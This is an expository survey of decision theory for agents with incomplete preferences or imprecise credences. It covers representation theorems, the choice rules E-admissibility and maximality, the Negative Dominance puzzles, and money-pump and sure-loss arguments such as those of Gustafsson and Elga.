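The usual axioms do not imply this bound. If the probabilities stay the same but r is worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, both right-hand sides become 0 and X is worth 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. These numbers agree with every recorded preference, even though r is worth nine times as much in state 1 as in state 2.

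State-independence doesn't exclude the table. It can only transfer a preference between two lotteries from one state to another, and the informative preferences here also involve X, whose prize varies with the state. Nau solved 14 linear programs to check which single-state preferences follow from the record and found only trivial ones, such as a preference for a larger chance of B over a smaller one.

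### A stronger axiom

Nau's solution is to let the agent transfer these mixed preferences too. Suppose it finds act Y at least as good as act Z. Suppose it still does after mixing in some chance of a further prize that depends on event E, namely lottery L on Y's side and lottery M on Z's. Strong state-independence requires the preference to survive if another event F replaces E, provided that the odds of the added part are small enough:

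new odds ≤ old odds × (lowest probability of E) / (highest probability of F)

The lowest probability of E must be above 0. If the mixture consists entirely of the added part, the condition reduces to the usual axiom.

Strong state-independence never rules out a pair that the usual axioms allow. Under a pair, the added part changes the comparison by an amount proportional to the probability of the event times u(L) − u(M). If M is the better lottery, the change counts against Y, and the additional effect is largest when E is as unlikely as possible and F as likely as possible. Reducing the odds by the ratio compensates for exactly that case.

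In the three-state example, the lowest probability of each state is 0.1, and the highest probabilities are 0.41, 0.444 and 0.8. The agent can therefore transfer the first coin-flip preference from state 1 to state 2 at 0.225 (0.1/0.444) times the original odds. The first round of these transfers raises the lowest value of X from 0.5 to 0.54, and further rounds raise it towards 0.564.

An analyst can skip these rounds and work directly with the pairs that fit the record. Nau proves that preferences satisfy the basic axioms and strong state-independence exactly when they are represented by some set of probability-utility pairs with all its weighted averages added (Theorem 4).

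### Inferring a preference from the impossibility of its opposite

Teddy Seidenfeld suggested to Nau a different remedy: keep the usual axiom and add a principle of indirect reasoning. Under this principle, if the agent could not rank Y at least as high as X without violating the axioms, it must prefer X to Y. In the three-state example, every pair that fits the record gives X a value above 0.54. The agent therefore cannot consistently hold that a 0.54 chance of B is at least as good as X, so it must prefer X to that chance. The same argument raises the lower bound on X to 0.564, so this principle and the stronger axiom give the same bounds.

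In favour of the principle, the agent may have to choose between X and the 0.54 lottery, and it seems odd to let it choose the lottery if it could never consistently prefer the lottery. Nau replies that dropping completeness was meant to loosen this connection between choice and preference. An agent that has not ranked two options can choose either without ranking it higher, so choosing the lottery does not imply any further preferences. The contradiction arises only if the agent declares the lottery at least as good as X, because state-independence then implies further preferences within single states.

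This reply seems right about choice, but it doesn't make the weaker axioms attractive. The only tables that favour the lottery give r different values in different states, and theorists adopt state-independence to exclude such tables. Strong state-independence expresses that commitment directly. However, it is a rule about ratios of lowest and highest probabilities, and few people could look at such a rule and say whether a rational agent should obey it.

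### What the economists' systems assume and deliver

*On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella 2015) uses a condition that plays the same role as Nau's axiom but is much easier to judge and doesn't mention probabilities. Suppose that, for each lottery act Y might yield, receiving that lottery in every state would be at least as good as act Z. Then Y must be at least as good as Z. For example, if a sure r and a 0.5 chance of B are each at least as good as Z, so is the act that yields r in state 1 and the 0.5 chance of B in state 2. Under any pair, the value of that act is a weighted average of the values of r and the 0.5 chance of B, neither of which is below the value of Z. Together with independence, continuity and a best and worst prize, this condition holds exactly when some set of pairs represents the agent's preferences.

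Galaabaatar and Karni instead start from strict preference and use it to define weak preference. On their definition, as Karni and Vierø explain, X is at least as good as Y if every option the agent strictly prefers to X is also one it strictly prefers to Y. The definition matters because the more common one, which treats X as at least as good as Y whenever the agent does not strictly prefer Y, conflicts with incompleteness when combined with both of the usual continuity conditions. An earlier working paper, Galaabaatar and Karni (2010), *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, showed that Bewley's model and the model with a single probability are special cases of their system.

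Ok and colleagues impose the most structure, because their partial completeness condition allows doubt about beliefs or about values but not both. An observer can refute the condition by finding two gaps in an agent's preferences. One is between a bet and a roulette lottery that both pay only B or W, and the other is between r and such a lottery. The agent torn between the low and high views has both gaps.

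The systems also differ in the prizes they allow. Riella's theorem for sets of pairs requires a finite list of prizes, as did all earlier exact axiomatisations of models with many probabilities and many utilities. The models with only one probability or only one utility allow the prizes to form any compact metric space, such as all sums of money between $0 and $100. This was the state of the theory in 2015, and a later paper that cites Riella is on multiple tastes and beliefs with an infinite prize space.

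| System | Condition on values across states | What represents the agent | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nau, basic axioms only | None | A convex set of tables | Finite |
| Seidenfeld and colleagues | Axioms 4 and 5 | Tables, some as close to state-independent as desired | Finite or countable |
| Nau, stronger version | Strong state-independence | A set of pairs | Finite |
| Riella | Comparing each possible lottery with a whole act | A set of pairs | Finite |
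| Galaabaatar and Karni, product form | Axioms that also separate beliefs from values | Every probability with every utility | Finite |
| Ok and colleagues | Partial completeness | One probability or one utility | Any compact metric space |

No theorem establishes which of these systems is correct, so a modeller has to choose one that fits the agent and the purpose. A set of pairs suits an agent that follows several advisers, and the product form suits one whose probabilities and utilities come from separate assessments. If the agent can rank every lottery with known chances, the modeller can use Bewley's model, which has simpler mathematics and allows a richer set of prizes. The 1995 system is worth its extra difficulty when the exact boundary of a strict preference matters or when the list of prizes is infinite.

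Some modellers assume the form they need. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) studies prices in a setting where the finite-prize theorem does not apply. It defines the agent's preferences by a finite list of probabilities and a finite list of utilities, and pairs every probability with every utility. This is legitimate for calculating prices, but gives no independent reason to think an investor's preferences have this form.

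A modeller can also drop state-independence altogether. Seidenfeld and colleagues think an agent's values sometimes vary with the state. For example, money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it. The set of tables from the basic axioms can describe such a person, but it no longer separates their beliefs from their values.

### Why the probabilities may not be the agent's beliefs

Even when the axioms single out one pair, its probabilities may differ from what the agent believes. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if a complete ordering satisfies independence and continuity, any probability function that gives positive probability to the same states can be paired with utilities that reproduce the ordering (Lemma 4.1). They construct these utilities by dividing each row of the table by the new probability of its state. The utilities generally vary with the state, but the ordering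 can still satisfy the state-independence axiom, because that axiom concerns only how the agent ranks lotteries within each state. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore do not adopt the convention of taking the agent's beliefs from the one representation with constant utilities.

With incomplete preferences, the convention can even make a precise belief look imprecise. Let state 1 be a serious illness, and let the prizes be sums of money. Suppose the agent is sure that its chance of falling ill is 0.2, but cannot decide whether money would matter less or more to it if it were ill. On the first view, B is worth 0.5 if the agent is ill and 1.125 if it is well. On the second, B is worth 1.5 if it is ill and 0.875 if it is well. Multiplying these values by the probabilities of illness and health gives 0.1 and 0.9 on the first view, and 0.3 and 0.7 on the second. If r is worth a tenth of B in both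 states on the first view, and four tenths of B in both states on the second, the resulting tables are the same as those of the low and high views.

An observer who assumes constant values would report that the agent's probability of illness ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the agent is unsure only about what money is worth. The observer could not detect the mistake by checking strong state-independence, because both tables satisfy it. If a doctor told the agent that the chance of illness was 0.2, its betting range would stay the same. This would suggest that the agent's doubt was not about the probability, but only if the agent believed the doctor, which the observer could not establish from its preferences between acts.

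## Choosing one option when the pairs disagree

A set of probability–utility pairs rules out some options but often leaves several, and the agent still has to choose one. Suppose the agent's values are settled, but its probability for an event E ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. It must choose between a bet worth 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, the opposite bet, and a sure prize worth 0.45. The bet on E has expected utility p(E) and the bet against E has 1 − p(E), so both range from 0.3 to 0.7. The unanimity rule therefore ranks none of the three options above another.

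### Three rules for choosing

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three rules for such cases:

- Maximality, which Walley appears to endorse: the agent may take any option unless some other available option has higher expected utility under every pair.
- E-admissibility, which Levi proposed: the agent may take an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one pair.
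- Worst-case choice, the cautious rule from earlier, which statisticians call Γ-maximin: the agent takes the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

| Option | Value at p(E) = 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Maximal | E-admissible | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bet against E | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sure prize | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes | No | Yes |

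At every probability, at least one of the two bets is worth 0.5 or more, so the sure prize is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality allows it, because the agent can't tell which bet is better and neither beats the sure prize across the whole range. E-admissibility still leaves both bets. Levi's full theory applies further tests to the remaining options, such as comparing their worst cases, but here the bets tie on that test because both have a worst case of 0.3.

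Suppose the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide between the two bets. Like the earlier mixture of opposite election bets, the toss is worth 0.5 at every probability. It beats the sure prize throughout the range, so the sure prize is no longer maximal. Worst-case choice now selects the toss. Both bets remain E-admissible, and the toss is too, because all three tie for best at p(E) = 0.5.

This follows from Walley's proof that maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same choices when the set of probabilities is convex and closed (it includes its boundary) and the agent can choose any mixture of the available options. The two rules therefore differ mainly when mixtures are unavailable. An agent can usually make a mixture by tossing a coin, but this helps an agent that chooses by worst case only if it can stick to the result. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds a bet with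 a worst case of 0.3 and would rather have the sure prize. This is a problem of planning choices in sequence.

With the same numbers, worst-case choice violates independence. The agent ranks the sure prize above the bet against E. Independence requires this ranking to hold when each option is mixed evenly with the bet on E. But the worst case is 0.375 for the mixture with the sure prize and 0.5 for the mixture with the bet against E, so the ranking reverses. E-admissibility avoids this problem because if neither of two options is E-admissible, no mixture of them is either.

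When utilities are unsettled, worst-case choice can also depend on the scale used to measure utility, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose a prize r has a utility between 0.1 and 0.4 on the scale from W to B. Its worst-case utility is 0.1, and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of B is worth 0.2, so the agent takes the lottery. If the agent instead measures utility in units of r, then r is always worth 1 and the lottery is worth between 0.5 and 2, so the agent takes r. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this problem because they compare options only within a single pair.

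Testing for a sure loss from simple bets does not distinguish the three rules, because all of them avoid it. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if a rule permits only the bet when the alternative is not betting. If several bets together lose money in every state, then under any probability function in the set, at least one of them has a negative expected value, and none of the three rules counts that bet as favourable.

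### What comparisons of two options miss

Maximality depends only on pairwise comparisons, while E-admissibility depends on the whole menu. Two agents with identical preferences between acts can therefore choose differently when there are three or more options.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane illustrate this in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* with two experts advising on a patient's treatment. The first expert assigns probability 0.4 to the patient having an allergy and 0.2 to the day being sunny. The second assigns 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the weather as irrelevant to the allergy. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 is worth 1 if the patient has the allergy and 0 otherwise. A third plan uses treatment 2 if the day is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy, with 0.01 subtracted from the resulting value.

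| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of their probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If the agent's set contains only the experts' two probability functions, the weather plan is not E-admissible, because neither expert ranks it first. Adding all their weighted averages makes the set convex. This changes none of the agent's preferences between two acts, but it makes the weather plan E-admissible. In the equal average, sunshine raises the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56, although both experts consider the two independent. So assuming convexity can change the advice an agent receives, even though it is harmless when we only want to represent preferences. Levi's and Walley's theories both require convex sets. Factoring a set wrongly can also change the advice, because an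 option may be best only under a combination of beliefs and values that the agent rejects.

Comparisons of two acts can also fail to distinguish two sets that are both convex. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states and three acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
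| Mixed act | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁ |

Two agents agree that p₁ is at most one third and that p₂ is never more than 2p₁. The mixed act is then never worth more than 0.2, and it can tie for best only if p₂ is exactly 2p₁ and p₁ is at most 0.2. Both agents allow p₂ = 2p₁ when p₁ is above 0.2 and exclude it when p₁ is below 0.2. They differ only in that one includes the probability function (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), where all three acts are worth 0.2. That agent may take the mixed act, while the other must reject it.

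No comparison between two acts can reveal this difference. If we draw the probability functions as points in a triangle, the points where two acts tie form a straight line. To isolate the disputed point, the line would have to pass through it with the rest of the set on one side. The only such line runs along the edge where p₂ = 2p₁, and it also passes through points that both agents include. Allowing mixtures doesn't help, since no mixture of the other two acts beats the mixed act throughout either agent's set. Disagreement over a single point would rarely matter in practice. The treatment example is more troubling because the two sets lead to different medical advice.

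If the agent's utilities are settled, choices from menus can identify any set of probabilities exactly. For each probability function, Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a menu whose options are all E-admissible only if the set contains that function. For example, to test whether an agent's set includes p(E) = 0.4, an observer can offer a sure 0.4, a bet worth 1 if E happens, and a bet worth two thirds if it doesn't. All three have the same expected utility when p(E) = 0.4. The bet on E is better than the sure 0.4 at any higher probability, and the bet against E is better than the sure 0.4 at any lower one. The sure 0.4 is therefore E-admissible only if the set includes p(E) = 0.4. Seidenfeld and the same two colleagues had proved a version of this result for convex sets in 2004.

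### Choice functions and what they cost

A choice function lists, for every menu, the options that the agent does not reject. It carries more information than a preference relation, which covers only menus of two options. If several options remain, the agent need not regard them as equally good.

Seidenfeld and colleagues give axioms for choice functions that parallel their axioms for preferences. If the agent rejects an option from a menu, it must still reject that option when the menu grows, and removing other rejected options must not make it acceptable. One set of options ranks below another if the agent rejects every member of the first set from the combined menu, and this ranking must satisfy independence and continuity. Another axiom requires the agent to reject an option from a menu if it would reject that option after all mixtures were added. Maximality violates this axiom in the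 example with the sure prize, because it permits the prize until the agent can use a coin to mix the other options.

Every agent that chooses by E-admissibility from a set of pairs satisfies these axioms. But for an agent that satisfies them, the axioms guarantee only almost state-independent utilities, so the difficulty with preferences that hold by no margin remains.

Collecting a choice function takes far more work than collecting pairwise preferences. With ten options, there are 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more options. The observer also has to ask which options the agent rejects, since seeing it take one option doesn't reveal whether it would have accepted another.

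A rejection from a large menu is also harder to use. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, show how to work out which further choices follow from a finite record when the utilities are known. Suppose the agent rejects one option from a menu and keeps three. Every probability function in its set must rank at least one of the three above the rejected option, but which one may differ between functions. The analyst has to consider every way of matching each rejected option with one kept option that could rank above it. Each way gives a convex set of probabilities, and the agent's set is the union of these sets, which may not be convex.

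To test whether an option is E-admissible, the analyst may have to solve a separate linear programme for every combination. Ten rejections, each from a menu where three options survived, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If every rejection came from a comparison of two options, one programme would be enough. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020) deals with choice rules other than E-admissibility, but it also finds that the amount of computation depends on the number and size of the recorded menus. It leaves an application to a real decision for future work.

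An analyst can limit this work by starting with pairwise questions, which establish most of the set's boundary, and asking about a larger menu only where the advice depends on it. In the treatment example, the analyst would only need to ask whether the agent rejects the weather plan when both treatments are available.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

These rules all build on the unanimity rule, so an objection to that rule affects them too. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzling case in 2010, and Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) sets it out in general form. Let A and B be prizes that the agent cannot rank, such as the secure job and the adventurous career, and let A+ and B+ be the same prizes with a dollar added. Even with the extra dollar, the agent has no preference between A and B+, or between B and A+. A fair coin decides which of two closed boxes gets A and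 which gets B, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar.

| | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B+ |
| Tails | B | A+ |

Suppose one of the agent's utility functions assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, another assigns 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B, and the dollar adds 0.01 under both. The left box is worth 0.5 and the right box 0.51 under either function, so the agent prefers the right box by unanimity. Yet it knows that if it opened both boxes, it would not prefer the contents of the right one.

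Hare concludes that the agent should take the dollar. If the coin had put A+ in the right box on heads and B+ on tails, that box would have been better however the coin landed. Swapping its contents between heads and tails leaves the chance of each prize unchanged, and the agent cares only about the prizes. This reasoning relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it better chances of getting prizes it prefers.

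Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales and colleagues, and Ryan Doody hold instead that the agent may take either box. They accept some form of the principle Hare called Recognition, under which an agent may take either of two options if, in every state, it has no preference between their outcomes. In support, they can argue that an agent may always defer to the preferences it would have if it knew everything relevant.

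Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that such deference cannot hold for every attitude. Suppose one gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though it is certain not to be indifferent after seeing the coin. Defenders of Recognition therefore need to explain why the agent may defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference.

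Francis and Gustafsson also explain why the dollar should matter. Suppose the prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Both boxes give the same chance of each career, so they offer the same fulfilment on average, but the average pay is a dollar higher in the right box. The right box is therefore at least as good on average in everything the agent cares about, which seems a better guide than how the agent would compare the contents after the coin had landed.

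### Negative Dominance

Lederman describes a harder case for the unanimity rule. Mira, an imaginary collector, values matchsticks and marbles but has no settled exchange rate between them. She would not prefer gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles to keeping her current collection, nor would she prefer the opposite trade. Lederman calls a coin toss between these two trades the Hard Game, and in it, moving prizes between heads and tails makes no difference.

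Suppose Mira's utility functions give matchsticks a weight w and marbles a weight 1 − w, where w ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Gaining four matchsticks for two marbles is worth 6w − 2, which is negative when w is below one third. Gaining four marbles for two matchsticks is worth 4 − 6w, which is negative when w is above two thirds. But the average of the two is exactly 1 for every w. By unanimity, Mira should prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has, although she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has.

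This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance. An agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible prize of the first to at least one possible prize of the second. Mira will end up with only one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has, so a preference for the game may seem to have no basis. Taking the dollar in Hare's case is consistent with Negative Dominance, because A+ is better than A, even though the two prizes appear under different results of the coin toss.

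Rejecting the unanimity rule alone does not solve the problem. Assume only that Mira is indifferent between a gamble and its average when nothing but the number of matchsticks, or nothing but the number of marbles, is at stake. Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The rest follows from independence:

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a coin toss for winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of a coin toss for four marbles.
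2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4), improves this gamble. She therefore prefers the improved gamble to what she has.
4. The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of either is as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
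5. By independence again, the improved gamble is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) shows formally that the conflict does not require Mira to be risk-neutral or to value each extra marble equally. The conflict also remains if she has firm preferences about many trades, as long as her preferences have gaps for suitable trades in both directions.

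The example also creates trouble for Recognition. Suppose Mira can bet either matchsticks or marbles on a coin toss. The matchstick bet wins or loses four matchsticks, while the marble bet loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. She should prefer the marble bet, because it gains one marble on average and the matchstick bet gains nothing. But if the matchstick bet loses on heads and wins on tails, she plausibly doesn't prefer the marble result in either case, so Recognition lets her choose the matchsticks. The best-developed theory that supports Recognition, which Hare formulated and then rejected, would even let her turn down a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks or loses her one.

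There are three main ways out of the conflict over the Hard Game. Francis and Gustafsson give up Negative Dominance. They imagine someone choosing either a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days of vacation or a coin toss between two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. This person may be unable to rank the first job against either of the others, yet the coin toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar or vacation day is worth as much to them as the last, they have good reason to prefer the first job to the coin toss. Francis and Gustafsson call it an "overall-ranking fetish" to insist that this preference must come from an overall ranking of the jobs.

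Lederman explores giving up independence instead. He constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance, stochastic dominance and a weaker form of independence, though he doubts whether it is correct. Giving up independence is a serious loss for anyone who wants to describe an agent by a set of pairs, since every derivation of such a set from preferences relies on independence.

The remaining response is to deny that rational preferences can be incomplete. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) develop a related argument about what is better overall in *Share the Sugar*. Suppose lives a and b are incomparable, and a+ is slightly better than a but still incomparable with b. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets life a and which gets life b. A second lottery gives both people a+ on heads and both b on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery, which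 suggests that it is better overall. But none of its possible outcomes is better than any possible outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it is not better.

This argument does not assume independence, so a theory that gives up independence to save Negative Dominance must also deny that the lottery with a+ is better. Tarsney and colleagues present the conflict as a reason to accept completeness, but they think the most natural response for those who still accept incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it is especially natural if a gap in preferences is an unsettled choice between several complete rankings. On that view, Mira is unsure about the exchange rate between matchsticks and marbles, and the Hard Game is worth the same at every rate she takes seriously. If she is not unsure in this way, the case for Negative Dominance is stronger, but a set of utility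 functions may then be the wrong way to describe her.

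## Planning a series of choices without being money-pumped

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of choices, each permissible, and still end up with less than it could have had. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, and some use it to argue that rational agents have no such gaps. One version of the argument applies to unsettled values and another to unsettled beliefs. In most replies to both, the agent uses its plans or past choices to decide between options it cannot rank.

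### Two swaps that leave the agent worse off

Suppose an agent has the secure job, A, and cannot rank it against the adventurous career, B. Let A− be the same job at a slightly lower salary. The agent prefers A to A−, but the pay cut is too small to make the agent prefer B to A−. For example, one of its utility functions may assign 0.7 to A, 0.69 to A− and 0.3 to B, while another assigns 0.3, 0.29 and 0.7. Someone offers to exchange A for B and then B for A−, and the agent knows about both offers from the start.

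```
Node 1
 ├─ keep A ..................... ends with A
 └─ swap A for B
     └─ Node 2
         ├─ keep B ............. ends with B
         └─ swap B for A− ...... ends with A−
```

An agent that accepts both swaps ends up with A−, although it could have kept A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out the premises behind this case, which apply at different points in the tree:

- At node 2, the agent has no preference between B and A−, so it may take A−. This relies on separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. The agent can no longer get A, so its loss is a sunk cost.
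- At node 1, the agent has no preference between A and B, and swapping lets it have B, so the swap seems permissible too.
- Over the two choices together, the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, which Gustafsson takes to be irrational.

The agent can lose in this series, but it doesn't have to. It could keep B at node 2, and then the exploiter has only traded one career for another. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if the agent could rationally refuse at some step. Cyclic preferences lead to forcing money pumps. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can face a series of offers in which it has to pay at the first step, because it foresees what it would choose later.

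### Turning a permitted loss into a required one

Gustafsson argues that gaps lead to forcing money pumps as well. He begins by showing that the agent already makes a mistake when it swaps A for B:

1. Accepting both swaps is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. By separability, taking A− at node 2 is not irrational, so the mistake must be the swap at node 1.
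4. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Swapping at node 1 is therefore a mistake even if the agent would go on to keep B.

The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent should not give up X for a later choice between Y and a worse version of X unless it prefers Y to X. An agent that follows this rule keeps A and avoids the money pump above, but following the rule harms it in a longer series of offers. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, let B− be slightly worse than B, and suppose all these changes are too small to make the agent prefer either the job or the career. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one.

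| Node | Offer | If the agent declines | What precaution implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | It goes to node 2 | It must accept |
| 2 | A−− | It goes to node 3 | It may accept or decline |
| 3 | B | It goes to node 4 | It must accept |
| 4 | B− | It keeps A | It may accept or decline |

The agent reasons backwards from the last choice. At node 4 it has no preference between A and B−, so declining B at node 3 could leave it with B− and could not get it anything it prefers to B. It must therefore take B at node 3. This means that at node 2 it effectively chooses between A−− and B, which it cannot rank, so declining A− at node 1 could leave it with A−− and could not get it anything it prefers to A−. It must therefore take A− at node 1, even though it could have kept A by declining all four offers.

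The argument assumes that the agent knows the whole series in advance and takes its own later choices into account. The agent has to trust itself to choose rationally at nodes it can reach without making a mistake, but not at others. Gustafsson also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so that if a gap survives some small loss on one side, it also survives some small loss on the other. Finally, he assumes that being rational is not a matter of luck, so preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. He concludes that rationality requires complete preferences, and uses this conclusion in his arguments for transitivity and for the full independence axiom.

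He thinks a limited mind can meet this requirement. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and an agent likewise needs only a disposition to rank options if it compares them. This answers the objection that an agent will never consider most pairs of options. It doesn't address cases where an agent considers a pair carefully and still has no ranking.

The rule of precaution seems odd when the agent is certain it would keep B at node 2. Gustafsson replies that his argument does not depend on what the agent expects, so it applies to a confident agent too. A policy of keeping B would protect the agent only if breaking the policy at node 2 were irrational, and separability implies that it is not. Anyone who rejects separability can therefore reject the rule of precaution, and with it the argument that the agent must pay.

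Van Hees and colleagues suggest that the preferences a small-improvement test reveals are a problem for rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga (2010) makes a parallel argument against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, replying to philosophers who hold that thin evidence calls for them. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it seems wrong to have any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste.

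Let H be a claim of this kind, and let the agent's credence in H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows in advance that it will be offered two bets, one after the other, and it learns nothing about H in between. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

| Bets accepted | H true | H false | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
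|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bet A is worth taking on its own if the probability of H is below 0.6, and bet B is if the probability is above 0.4. The agent's credence includes probabilities below 0.4 and above 0.6, so the unanimity rule lets it refuse each bet when it is offered. But if it refuses both, it gets nothing when it could have had $5 for certain by taking both. An agent with a precise credence never does this, because every probability is either below 0.6 or above 0.4. Elga notes that for any imprecise credence there are two bets that create the same problem.

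Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. His only argument for it is to ask readers to imagine someone who refuses both. Levi accepted that such a person could be rational, because he saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Seidenfeld wrote in 1984 that he could not say whether refusing both sides of a bet was cowardice, but was "sure that cowards may be rational". Elga's premise seems hard to deny for an agent that knows both offers are coming and cares only about money, because even the unanimity rule ranks refusing both bets below accepting both when the agent compares whole plans.

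An agent could avoid the problem by betting as if its credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. Elga objects that the agent would then have to treat $45 as the exact value of a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If its evidence is too weak to justify a credence of 0.45, it is also too weak to justify that price. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows the agent's credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then wants bet B. But refusing a bet gives the agent no evidence about H, so it is no reason to change its credence, just as putting on a poncho is no reason to become confident of rain.

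### Looking ahead

An agent that judges each bet separately by its worst expected value must refuse both, because those values are −5 and −7.5. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that the same agent would accept both if it looked ahead. If it had accepted bet A, adding bet B would raise its worst expected value from −5 to 5, so it would accept B. If it had refused A, it would refuse B as well. Its first choice is therefore between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so it accepts A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not refute this look-ahead rule.

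Worst-case choice also avoids the loss from the two swaps. With the utilities given earlier, A and B both have a worst case of 0.3 and A− has one of 0.29, so the agent never takes A−. But this rule ranks every option, so relying on it means giving up incomplete preferences rather than defending them.

*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) proposes a forward-looking rule that leaves the agent some freedom. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley, 2019) explains that under this rule, the agent avoids any step that could begin a series of choices that is best under none of its probabilities. Refusing bet A could lead to refusing both bets, so the agent has to accept bet A. If we extend the rule to unsettled values, the agent also has to keep A in the two-swap case, since giving it up could lead to A−.

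This works only if at least one available step is safe. In Gustafsson's four offers, accepting A− is already a loss, and declining it could lead to A−−. Gustafsson also describes a simpler case in which one branch leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−. Whichever branch the agent takes, it may later choose a worse version of something the other branch offered. Sud constructs a harder series of bets to repair Elga's argument. To avoid a loss in cases like these, an agent needs a constraint on its later choices as well as its first.

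### Following one pair throughout

An agent could pick one pair of a probability and a utility function from its set and use it for the whole series of choices. If it uses the utility function that favours the secure job, it keeps A. If it uses the other, it swaps A for B and then keeps B. With Elga's bets, it accepts only bet A if the probability it uses is below 0.4, only bet B if it is above 0.6, and both if it is in between. In each case, the agent avoids a result that is sure to be worse than another it could have had, because all its choices maximise the same expected utility.

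Sarah Moss has developed a theory of this kind for imprecise credences, in which an agent "identifies with" one probability function and may switch to another only rarely and not as a strategy. Susanna Rinard reaches a similar result in a different way. She holds that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse bet A, and likewise for bet B, but that the agent definitely may not refuse both, because refusing both is not permissible under any probability function in the set.

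Bradley objects that these theories, and Sud's, forbid the very choices that lead many people to accept imprecise credences. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the chances of the bets they choose. No single probability supports both preferences, since the first requires blue to have a probability below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. If an agent faces the two choices in quick succession, with a separate draw for each, it can choose this way while following one probability only by setting blue at exactly one third and breaking ties. With a small bonus on the blue bet, that agent would have to choose blue, although people who dislike unknown chances would plausibly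 still choose red.

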